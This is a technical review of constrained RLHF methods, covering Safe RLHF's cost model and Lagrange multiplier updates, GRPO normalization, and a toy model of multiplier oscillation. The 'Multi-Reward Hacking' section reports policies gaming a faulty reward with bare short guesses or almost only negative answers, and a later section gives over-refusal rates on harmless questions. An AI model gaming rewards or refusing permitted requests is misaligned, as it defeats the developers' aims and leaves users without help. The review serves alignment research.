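The search did not always find the best thresholds. One example run settled on a local maximum, while another reached the global one. The search also measures quality only when the policy reaches its next target, so it sometimes missed a region of high quality that the policy passed through on the way. The researchers caution that the range of achievable threshold pairs was small, so the initial candidates could easily have included a good one.

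A further test added BLEU as a third reward. The search again beat PPO, using a third of the total training steps. However, BLEU is one of the six metrics in the quality score, so this policy was trained directly on part of the score used to evaluate it.

### How convincing is the evidence?

The quality score is the weakest part of the experiment. In one test conversation, a doctor has just told a patient with a sore throat that they will be examined. All-PPO's reply, a question about "the most important step of your quest", scored 0.63. In another, a university has rejected a student, and PPO-SAT's reply, a sensible question about whether something had happened to them, scored 0.62. Differences of a few hundredths between methods may therefore mean little to a reader. METEOR, one of the rewards, also measures overlap with the same original line as half of the quality score, which makes it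 an unusually close proxy for that score.

The method requires repeated measurements of true quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of every approach they tested. The surface fit used about 200 measurements. These take almost no effort with automatic metrics, but with human raters, each one would require new judgments on a sample of responses.

A developer who can collect that many judgments could also use them to pick the best checkpoint from an ordinary PPO run. The researchers argue that early stopping works poorly for composite rewards, but they did not include it as a baseline. With a single reward model, early stopping should be a strong competitor, because the constraint then only determines where to stop.

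Constraints also leave a developer with as many numbers to tune, since two rewards need two thresholds instead of two weights. The thresholds are easier to work with because a developer can estimate them by watching where quality peaks, and they don't depend on the length of the run. But they are specific to a reward model, and an error of 10% was enough to lose much of the benefit.

### A re-implementation with a learned reward model

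*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ξ-PPO on a larger scale as a baseline for its own method. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model measured true quality, and proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters were trained on its labels. Each run used only one reward, which is the setting where ξ-PPO has the least to offer.

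To set the threshold, the researchers ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score began to fall in each run, and took the most conservative of these points. This choice may have limited how much the constrained policy could improve.

They also replaced tanh with clipping, which limits the multiplier to between −1 and 1. Their large batches left few training steps, and with tanh the multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraint, and low for too long after a violation. Clipping doesn't slow the multiplier's changes near the ends of its range, so it removes the cause of these delays, but it doesn't address the oscillation.

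The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. Constrained PPO also had the most unstable response lengths of the methods they tested, and they attribute its instability to the Lagrangian approach in general.

The gold score can change while the proxy score stays steady because many different policies have the same average proxy score. In theory, minimizing KL singles out one of them, but during training the policy can move among them for a long time.

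Dai and colleagues give evidence on why it matters which of these policies training produces. They classed a response as supported if all its tokens were plausible continuations under the reward model's training data. In one experiment, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons involving supported responses, but only 58% of those involving unsupported ones. Two policies can therefore have the same average proxy score even though one gets much more of it from unsupported responses, which the proxy scores less reliably.

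Their own method, behavior-supported policy optimization, targets this directly. It assigns a very low value to any token that the reward model's training data makes extremely unlikely, and leaves the other values unchanged. It had the highest gold score at all three proxy sizes and the highest win rate against the starting model, ahead of ξ-PPO and four other baselines. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so the ranking deserves some caution. Their follow-up test with GPT-4o as the judge did not include ξ-PPO.

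### Multipliers and GRPO

In a more recent test, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026, *Multi-Reward Hacking*) used GRPO on mathematics problems. The main reward was for correct answers. An additional reward went either to responses shorter than 200 tokens or to negative final answers, which imitates a faulty grader. They compared methods including a Lagrangian version based on Moskovitz and colleagues' work. The table shows the share of held-out problems that two Qwen3 models solved at least once in four attempts.

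| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Extra reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

The Lagrangian version did no better than a plain sum. With the brevity reward, both models learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens. With the other reward, 99.9% of the smaller model's answers and 92% of the larger model's were negative, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of problems. The Lagrangian approach also collapsed on Llama models.

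A working cap near 5% on negative answers would have prevented this, so either the constraints permitted the behavior or the multipliers did not enforce them. A μ-PPO-style constraint only sets a minimum for each reward, so it would permit any number of negative answers.

GRPO's normalization probably explains the weak enforcement. GRPO divides each response's gap from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Li and colleagues combined the rewards before this step. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. If the weight on brevity is 0.9, the short responses have a reward of 0.9 and an advantage of 1.73. If the weight is 0.1, the advantage is still 1.73, because the gap and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Lowering the multiplier therefore has no effect on such a group unless the multiplier reaches zero.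 These groups are common early in training, when the models solve few problems.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyze the general form of this problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. When the rewards and costs share one standard deviation, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of every other term. They instead standardize each reward and cost separately, then apply the multipliers. In the example, the short responses would then have an advantage of 1.73 times the multiplier, so the advantage would shrink with the multiplier, as it should. This is closer to the original algorithm, which also combined advantages rather than rewards.

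Standardizing each reward and cost separately changes the objective, because it measures each in units of its own spread. Girgis and colleagues do not claim that this preserves the original Lagrangian exactly. In practice, it improved the multipliers' behavior. On a grid navigation task, a driving benchmark and mathematics problems, their method stayed closer to the specified limits and matched or improved task performance.

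Separate standardization is not enough without adaptive multipliers. When Li and colleagues also tried it with fixed equal weights, their models collapsed as badly as before.

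## Safe RLHF: a multiplier between helpfulness and harmlessness

A multiplier can also limit an undesirable quantity, such as harm. In Safe RLHF, a reward model scores how helpful a response is, a separate cost model scores how harmful it is, and training maximizes the reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. The multiplier λ is the weight on the cost. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Safe RLHF* as the first combination of RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, the study of how to train policies under constraints.

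Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some prompts. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the instruction better than a refusal, but it is much more harmful. An annotator who has to pick the better response overall must decide how much each goal matters. That decision becomes part of the reward model, where the developer can't adjust it.

### Two judgments of the same responses

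Dai and colleagues therefore collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotators then ranked pairs of responses twice, once on each criterion, ignoring the other.

Annotators found it hard to judge helpfulness and safety separately, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers also checked a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones. The improvement was moderate, and annotators still disagreed on about a third of the comparisons.

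### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the helpfulness rankings. A cost model trained the same way would have no fixed zero point, so a constraint such as "keep the average cost below zero" would be meaningless.

The safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point. Let y₁ be the more harmful response in a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for the pair is

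−log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ · C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ · C(y₂) ).

The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe responses below zero.

Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. The three terms of the cost model's loss are then 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term at 0.05, but the total rises to 2.18 because the safe response now has a cost of 2, which raises the third term to 2.13. The loss therefore depends on where zero lies, so training pushes the costs toward a particular zero point.

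Dai and colleagues interpret the extra terms as comparisons with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero. An unsafe response should count as more harmful than the borderline response, and a safe one as less harmful. Nobody has to write it, because the safety label already gives the result of the comparison.

This also gives the costs a scale. A response with a cost of 0 has a 50% chance of being more harmful than the borderline, and one with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance. The scale is less trustworthy than the zero point, though. The researchers' plot of test responses covers costs from −20 to 20, and a cost of 10 would imply 99.995% certainty. The cost models classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two, so such extreme values probably imply more certainty than the models' accuracy justifies.

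Both kinds of data were useful. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less effectively. This is probably because rankings also distinguish between two unsafe responses, so the policy can learn to be less harmful even when everything it writes is unsafe. Without the labels, there would be no threshold for adjusting λ, and the method would reduce to a fixed weight.

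### From every response to the average

The original goal is to maximize expected reward while every response to every prompt has a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Dai and colleagues relaxed the constraint to one on the average:

maximize E[ R(x, y) ] subject to J_C = E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0.

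The average cost must therefore be at most −d. The conference slides for *Safe RLHF* (2024) describe d as a setting "to overshoot the constraint".

Overshooting makes sense because an average can hide many harmful responses. Suppose every harmful response has a cost of 5 and every harmless one has a cost of −5. A threshold of 0 on the average cost then allows up to half the responses to be harmful, while a threshold of −3 allows up to a fifth. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that a safe average does not guarantee that each response is safe.

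### The training loss

The policy is trained with PPO on a combination of reward and cost. The textbook version, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* documents for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, simply subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. Dai and colleagues also divide the result by 1 + λ:

( reward − λ · cost ) / (1 + λ).

The weights on reward and cost then always add up to 1, so a large λ shifts the balance without making the policy's updates larger.

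The division creates a problem for the KL penalty. If the whole penalty were part of the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ). At λ = 5, it would have only a sixth of its normal strength, just when training was pushing hardest against harmful responses. Dai and colleagues avoid this by subtracting half the penalty from the reward and adding the other half to the cost. With ℓ standing for the log ratio between the policy and the reference model, the combined signal is

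[ (r − βℓ/2) − λ(c + βℓ/2) ] / (1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − βℓ/2.

The KL penalty now has a weight of β/2 for every value of λ. But the weight on the reward changes with λ, so the penalty per unit of KL divergence, measured in units of reward, is β(1 + λ)/2. The table uses the published β of 0.1.

| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | KL coefficient per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
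| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 5.05 |

λ therefore does two jobs. Raising it shifts the balance toward harmlessness, and it also makes the policy more reluctant to leave the reference model for the sake of extra reward. This matters for the comparison with fixed weights below.

Taken literally, the published loss clips the reward and cost terms separately and then reverses the sign of the cost term, which also reverses the effect of the clip. With the published clip range of 0.1, lowering a harmful token's probability should stop reducing the loss once the probability has fallen by 10%, but under the formula it still reduces the loss after a fall of 30%. Combining the two advantages before clipping, as Moskovitz and colleagues did, avoids this flaw.

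The full loss also includes a supervised term that trains the policy to imitate the answers in the Alpaca instruction dataset. Like the KL penalty, this term discourages the policy from changing too much.

### Updating the multiplier

Safe RLHF applies the usual multiplier rule on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J_C.

Updating ln λ instead of λ keeps λ positive without a floor at zero. The extra factor of λ comes from the chain rule, since the derivative of λ · J_C with respect to ln λ is λ · J_C. J_C is estimated with a moving average of the cost model's outputs because a single batch would be too noisy.

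Take the settings of the third round, with α = 0.04, λ = 1 and a threshold of −3, and suppose the average cost is −1. The average response is already on the safe side of zero, but it is 2 above the threshold, so J_C = 2. The update gives

ln λ = 0 + 0.04 · 1 · 2 = 0.08,

so λ becomes 1.083, and the weight on cost rises from 50% to 52%. If the average cost were −5 instead, J_C would be −2 and λ would fall to 0.923.

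A standard additive rule with the same step size would give 1.08 and 0.92, so the two rules hardly differ at λ = 1. They differ more at other values of λ, because the relative step in Safe RLHF grows with λ.

Dai and colleagues changed the settings between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average cost (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
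| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight of the supervised term | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The first round only required the average cost to be on the borderline, and λ moved slowly. The later rounds required a safety margin and let λ move four times as fast. A threshold of −3 may also not be the same standard it would have been in round 1, because in rounds 2 and 3 the researchers trained the cost model with a small penalty on large outputs, which shrinks the scale of the costs.

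The formula has no upper limit on λ, but a copy of the training script from PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group that released Safe RLHF, caps it at 5. The script starts adjusting λ immediately and averages the cost over a window of 128. Other values in the copy, including an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, differ from the published ones. The copy accompanies another user's model, so the original runs may have used a different cap and window.

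Even with λ capped at 5, the cost can receive 83% of the combined weight because of the division by 1 + λ. Raising the cap to 100 would increase that share only to 99%.

The average cost over a window of 128 is still somewhat noisy. If the window is measured in responses and their costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average has a standard error of 0.44. At λ = 1 and the script's α of 0.1, this noise changes λ by about 4% per update. A longer window would reduce the noise but also include more responses from older versions of the policy.

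### From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran the process three times, producing models called Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, they collected responses from the latest model, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also red-teamed the current model, trying to provoke harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to the training data.

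On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, the gains correspond to these win rates against Alpaca-7B:

| Criterion and judge | Elo gain | Implied win rate |
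|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, people | 364 | 89% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 | 245 | 80% |
| Harmlessness, people | 238 | 80% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-4 | 268 | 82% |

These are large gains on both criteria. Dai and colleagues report that the multiplier also behaved as intended. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly improved its helpfulness while maintaining its harmlessness.

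However, these results are for the whole process, and much besides the multiplier changed between rounds. The conference version of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the composition of the data.

| Data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Of these, from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
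| Pairs in which both are unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |

About a tenth of the prompts in the last two rounds came from red-teaming and targeted the current model's weaknesses. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 generated a refusal but still recommended a concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, while Beaver-v3 refused without naming any weapon. Dai and colleagues credit red-teaming with making the later models more harmless. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so part of the test closely resembled the new training data.

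New responses probably helped as well. Alpaca-7B's answers alone would have given the cost model few examples of refusals that still contain harmful advice. Each new round added examples of the policy's current mistakes, and such examples are useful however reward and cost are weighted.

The limits on drift also became looser. The weight of the supervised term fell from 8 to 1, and each round used the previous round's model as its reference model. The KL penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved in each round, but not how far it moved from Alpaca-7B over all three rounds.

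We can't tell how much of the drop from 53% to 2% is due to the multiplier, because no control run went through the same three rounds of new data and red-teaming with λ fixed. The multiplier may well have contributed little, since a fixed weight on cost would also have reduced harm in every round.

### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing Safe RLHF with training on r − νc, where ν is a fixed weight. They tried ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved them less than Safe RLHF did.

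This result is surprising in theory. Once the adaptive run has settled, λ stays constant and the policy is the best one for that value, so a run that used this value from the start should have the same optimum.

A gap in the grid of fixed weights can't explain a model that is better on both goals. The optimal policy for ν = 1 maximizes f minus the expected cost, where f is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. If another policy had both a higher f and a lower expected cost, it would have a higher value of f minus expected cost, so the first policy would not be optimal. The same argument works for any positive ν.

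Therefore, if training reaches the optimum and the KL penalty is the same, no method can beat a fixed-weight policy on both reward and cost. A coarse grid of weights can miss the balance a developer wants, but it can't make every tested weight worse on both scores. If Safe RLHF was ahead on both helpfulness and harmlessness, then training fell short of the optimum, the KL penalties differed, GPT-4's judgments did not match the reward and cost scores, or the difference was chance.

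The KL penalty is a plausible reason for Safe RLHF and fixed-weight runs to differ. A fixed-weight run has the same optimum as Safe RLHF only if its KL coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2. If the fixed-weight runs kept the ordinary β of 0.1, the two methods match only at a weight of 1. When the constraint is easy to meet and λ falls toward zero, Safe RLHF's effective coefficient falls toward 0.05, so reward counts up to twice as much relative to the KL penalty as in a run with the ordinary coefficient.

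For large weights, the difference is reversed. At a weight of 100, an ordinary KL penalty of 0.1 is only 0.001 per nat relative to each unit of cost, while Safe RLHF's would be about 0.05. The fixed-weight run could then drift very far from the reference model to reduce cost a little more. Its poor helpfulness would be partly due to weak regularization, and dividing by 1 + ν might have prevented it.

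Adjusting λ could still help by changing the path of training. PPO doesn't reach the optimum in a typical run, so a policy that first learns to avoid harm and then recovers helpfulness might end up better than one trained with constant weights. The experiment can't separate this effect from the other explanations.

A better test would be to rerun the training with λ fixed at the value it settles on and a matching KL penalty, and to repeat both versions with several random seeds. If the results were equal, the multiplier's benefit would be finding that weight.

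One adaptive run could replace a search over seven weights. Some tuning remains, as Dai and colleagues changed the threshold, the starting λ and the step size between rounds. But a threshold on a cost model with a meaningful zero is easier to choose than a weight, which depends on the scales of two separate models.

### Safe RLHF with images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about images. Annotators focused on different parts of an image, which made their safety labels less consistent, so the researchers added severity levels (minor, moderate and severe) to the labels for unsafe responses.

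The cost model needed much more data than the reward model. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model picked the preferred response 82% of the time, while the cost model did so only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The cost model also distinguished safe from unsafe responses in 66% of cases. With 30,000 pairs, its accuracy rose to 80% on preferences and 90% on safety. A multiplier that relies on a cost model trained on too little data would respond mostly to noise.

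Ji and colleagues found that plain multiplier updates could make training collapse. To prevent this, they used a "budget bound", which is the additive rule from the background section with a cap on the multiplier, though their appendix still prints the logarithmic rule from Safe RLHF. If the constraint requires a λ above the cap, the multiplier stays at the cap and training behaves like a run with a fixed penalty, which is not guaranteed to meet the threshold.

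The training curve in "Safe RLHF" shows the multiplier λ rising quickly to its cap, because the starting model was too harmful, and staying there while the cost fell. Then λ, the reward and the cost fluctuated, with the cost close to its threshold. Finally, the reward and cost leveled off and λ fell to zero.

Ji and colleagues describe the last phase as convergence, but λ should end at zero only if a policy trained on reward alone would stay within the cost limit. Their results make that doubtful. A LLaVA-1.6 model trained with PPO only for helpfulness became slightly less safe, winning 45% of safety comparisons with the original model on their main test set. The run may have ended before optimizing for reward could raise the cost again.

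The most useful experiment varied the starting value of λ on Qwen2-VL-7B. When λ stayed fixed, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When λ could adapt, the final model won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, regardless of the starting value. This is good evidence that adaptation protects against a badly chosen λ. It doesn't show that adaptation beats a well-chosen fixed value, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such a value might achieve both goals.

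Averaged over three base models and five test sets, models trained with Safe RLHF-V beat the originals in 68% of safety comparisons and 72% of helpfulness comparisons, as judged by GPT-4o. Both safety and helpfulness improved in every case. But training only for safety could reduce harm much further. On the main test set, LLaVA-1.5 won 96% of safety comparisons after PPO on safety alone, and 58% after Safe RLHF-V. This gap is partly by design, because a constrained method only has to keep cost below a threshold, and a stricter threshold should narrow it.

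### Comparisons by other groups

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained three newer base models with Safe RLHF and several other methods, all on data from the Safe RLHF project. Their method, Preference Vector, trains separate models for and against each goal, then adds the parameter differences between these models to the base model. Reward Soup, another baseline, uses PPO to train one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then merges their parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

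| Base model | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| | Reward Soup | 5.55 | 8.65 |
| | Preference Vector | 5.64 | 7.89 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| | Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 |
| | Preference Vector | 6.09 | 8.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe RLHF | 3.40 | 8.47 |
| | Reward Soup | 4.90 | 8.70 |
| | Preference Vector | 4.97 | 7.36 |

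Safe RLHF did well on LLaMA-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B it was by far the least helpful method while remaining very harmless. A multiplier that stayed too high could explain this result, although an inaccurate reward model could also cause it.

Reward Soup is the most informative comparison because it also uses PPO but has no multiplier. It was more harmless than Safe RLHF on all three base models and more helpful on two, so an adaptive λ is not necessary for a good balance. Reward Soup took 31 hours to train on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 19 for Safe RLHF and 4 for Preference Vector.

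In a human evaluation, participants ranked answers from four methods. Safe RLHF won 32% of comparisons on helpfulness and 55% on harmlessness, while Preference Vector won 78% and 52%. Safe RLHF's model also refused to answer 21% of harmless factual questions, compared with 19% for Reward Soup and 10% for Preference Vector. The exact ranking is uncertain because the researchers were testing their own method against baselines. Still, the weak helpfulness on one base model suggests that the multiplier's settings don't transfer automatically.

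*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* compares Beaver-v3 with methods that train directly on preference data and need less memory. Beaver-v3 had the best results on test prompts from the Safe RLHF project. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that often prompt false answers, the paper's own method did better than every other model, including Beaver-v3. The Safe RLHF project had trained the reward and cost models used for scoring, so Beaver-v3's lead on the project's own prompts is less impressive.

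The same paper tested its method with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The researchers then continued training the λ = 2 model with an adaptive λ, which improved its scores considerably in less than an hour. They did not compare this with training for the same extra time with λ still fixed at 2, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the additional training.

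## Why multipliers oscillate in language model training

A multiplier responds to harm only after the cost model has measured it, and the policy takes time to respond to the multiplier. These two lags can produce a cycle. Suppose a Safe RLHF run starts with an average cost above its threshold. λ rises, and over many updates the policy learns to avoid harmful responses. But λ keeps rising until the cost falls to the threshold. At that point λ is at its peak and the penalty is stronger than it needs to be, so the policy keeps getting more cautious.

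The cost then falls well below the threshold, and λ starts to decrease. The multiplier keeps decreasing until the cost has risen back to the threshold, but by then λ is too low to hold the cost there. Harmful responses return, and the cycle repeats.

### Delays particular to RLHF

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues use a moving average of the cost, which is always somewhat out of date. If it covers the last five updates with equal weights, its measurements are two updates old on average, and if it covers the last 101, they are 50 updates old on average.

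PPO adds to the delay by using each batch several times. Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained RLHF makes 100 multiplier updates in a row from the same set of responses. If those responses violate a constraint, the multiplier can keep rising through all 100 updates, even if the policy satisfies the constraint halfway through.

A critic can also lag behind changes in λ. Suppose a single critic has learned to predict r − λc with λ at 0.5, and λ then rises to 1. On a prompt where the policy's average cost is 4, the prediction is now 2 too high. Every response to that prompt, including the safest one, looks worse than it should until the critic adjusts. Safe RLHF and constrained RLHF avoid this problem by estimating a separate advantage for each score.

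Changes in the mix of prompts can move λ even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the average cost is −5 on ordinary prompts and 3 on red-team prompts, and the threshold is −3. A batch with 10% red-team prompts has an average cost of −4.2, which lowers λ. With 30%, the average is −2.6, which raises λ. Dai and colleagues changed the mix at the start of each round of Safe RLHF and reset λ at the same time, so their planned changes could not cause a cycle within a round, though random differences between batches could still move λ.

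### A toy model

A model with one number for the policy and one for the multiplier is enough to show when cycles appear and when they die out. Let θ describe the policy, and let both the reward and the cost equal θ, so that more reward always means more harm. The KL penalty is βθ²/2, which puts the reference model at θ = 0, and the constraint is θ ≤ 1. The Lagrangian is

L = θ − βθ²/2 − λ(θ − 1).

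Each training step moves θ up the slope of L with step size η, and moves λ by α times the violation:

θ ← θ + η(1 − βθ − λ)

λ ← λ + α(θ − 1).

Both updates use the values from before the step. Their fixed point is θ = 1 and λ = 1 − β, which solves the constrained problem if β is below 1.

Let u and v be the distances of θ and λ from the solution. The updates then become

u ← (1 − ηβ)u − ηv

v ← v + αu.

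The standard way to solve such a pair is to look for solutions in which each step multiplies u and v by the same number z. Substituting gives a quadratic equation:

z² − (2 − ηβ)z + 1 − η(β − α) = 0.

Its discriminant is η(ηβ² − 4α). If 4α is greater than ηβ², the discriminant is negative and the two values of z are complex, so θ and λ oscillate around the solution. The two values have the same absolute value and their product is 1 − η(β − α), so each step multiplies the size of the oscillations by the square root of that product. The oscillations therefore shrink only if α is less than β.

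With β = η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, 4α (0.2) exceeds ηβ² (0.001), so the run cycles. A full cycle takes about 89 steps, and the swings shrink by half about every 277 steps. The table shows a run that starts at the limit with no penalty for harm.

| Step | θ (limit 1) | λ (solution 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 22 | 2.21 | 0.83 |
| 45 | 0.95 | 1.71 |
| 67 | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| 89 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
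| 111 | 1.97 | 0.85 |

The violation is worst at step 22. λ peaks at step 45, at almost twice its correct value, when θ is already back within the limit. By step 67, the policy has lost all of its reward, and by step 111 it is violating the constraint again by nearly as much as at step 22.

### The KL penalty as damping

If β is zero, the oscillations grow by a factor of √(1 + ηα) at every step, so they grow however small the step sizes are. In this model, the KL penalty damps the oscillations by pulling θ back toward the reference model. The pull gets stronger as θ moves further away, regardless of λ.

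The KL penalty also determines whether θ converges in the toy model when λ is fixed at the right value. With β = 0.1 and λ fixed at 0.9, θ moves steadily to 1, halving its distance from 1 about every 69 steps. With β = 0, the right value of λ is 1, and the reward and the λ term cancel exactly, so the slope is zero everywhere and θ stays where it started. Moskovitz and colleagues point to this kind of failure when they argue for adapting the multipliers. They note that fixing multipliers at their optimal values does not guarantee convergence to a saddle point.

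A developer could try to avoid cycles by making the multiplier slower. In the example, the cycles disappear when α is at most 0.00025, which is 1/200 of the value in the table. But a slow multiplier takes a long time to stop a violation. Starting from the same point with α = 0.00025, θ peaks at about 7.6 after 200 steps. A larger β would allow a faster multiplier without cycles, but in a real model it would also hold back harmless improvements.

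The adaptive KL controller can reduce this damping. It lowers β whenever the divergence is below its target, as it is at the start of training, when λ is also far from its final value. A run that adapts both β and λ may therefore have the least damping early in training, when damping is most important.

### The effect of delay

The order of the updates also affects the swings. If each step updates the policy first and then updates λ from the new policy's cost, the product of the two values of z is 1 − ηβ, which doesn't depend on α. The swings then shrink at any reasonable multiplier step, and in the example they halve every 138 steps instead of every 277.

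Using the old cost instead of the new one amounts to a delay of one step. For longer delays, the toy model gives a simple approximate rule. If the cost measurement is D steps old, the cycles die out only if αD is less than β. (The rule holds as long as D is short compared with the cycle.)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, a delay of two steps cancels the damping. If the simultaneous updates use the average cost over the last five steps instead of the latest cost, the delay rises from one step to three, and the swings double roughly every 290 steps instead of shrinking.

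In constrained RLHF, where 100 multiplier updates rely on one set of responses, the average delay is about 50 updates. If the rule applied here, α would have to be about 50 times smaller than β. It may not apply exactly, because Moskovitz and colleagues also limited the range of their multipliers and used little momentum. Still, it suggests why a step size that seems small can cause oscillation.

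The policy's learning rate η affects the shape of the swings but not whether they grow. The swings in λ are about √(α/η) times as large as those in θ, so a slower policy means wider swings in λ. Dai and colleagues gradually lowered the policy's learning rate in the first round of Safe RLHF and kept it constant in the other two. Lowering only the policy's rate makes the multiplier faster relative to the policy toward the end of training.

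### Average and last iterates

A run can satisfy its constraint on average without ever settling down. In the toy model, λ changes by α times the violation at each step, so adding up the changes over T steps gives

average violation = (final λ − initial λ) / (αT).

If λ stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero as T grows, no matter how much θ swings. In the example, λ is 0.18 after 89 steps, so the average violation is 0.18/(0.05 × 89), or 0.04. The average θ over that cycle is 1.04, although θ went from 2.21 to −0.08.

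Most guarantees for standard primal-dual training are of this kind. Moskovitz and colleagues cite one for constrained reinforcement learning whose bound on the average violation shrinks with the fourth root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many iterations. They acknowledge that their own method guarantees convergence only for averages, not for the final policy and multipliers.

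An average policy is hard to deploy because averaging a neural network's parameters over a run does not average its behavior. A developer could get the right average cost by keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each conversation. But some users would then get the model from step 22 and others the model from step 67, so many individual conversations would exceed the safety limit even though the average met it.

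### The logarithmic update in Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ by α times λ times the violation. For small steps, this changes λ by about αλ² times the violation, so the same violation changes λ 100 times as much at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.1.

In the last two rounds, α was 0.04 and the threshold was −3, so an average cost of zero, on the border between safe and unsafe, was 3 above the threshold. If the average cost stays at zero under these settings, λ takes about 825 steps to climb from 0.01 back to 1, then only another ten to pass 100.

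If λ is 100 and the average cost is 3 below the threshold, the next update lowers ln λ by 0.04 × 100 × 3 = 12, so λ drops to about 0.0006. If the cost then rose to 3 above the threshold again, λ would take about 13,600 steps to return to 1.

When steps are small, the rule has no inherent bias toward raising or lowering λ. For a given violation, 1/λ changes by a constant amount per step, so λ takes about as long to fall from 1 to 0.01 as to climb back. The imbalance comes from large steps at high λ. At λ = 100, increasing 1/λ by the usual 0.12 would lower λ to 7.7, but the actual update lowers it much further.

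These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and assume a constant violation and no cap on λ. They may also require more steps than a real run has. In the third round, Dai and colleagues went through 5,550 prompts four times in batches of 16 per device, which is about 1,400 batches on a single device and fewer on several. If λ starts at 1, a run of that length leaves little time for it to fall to 0.01 and rise again.

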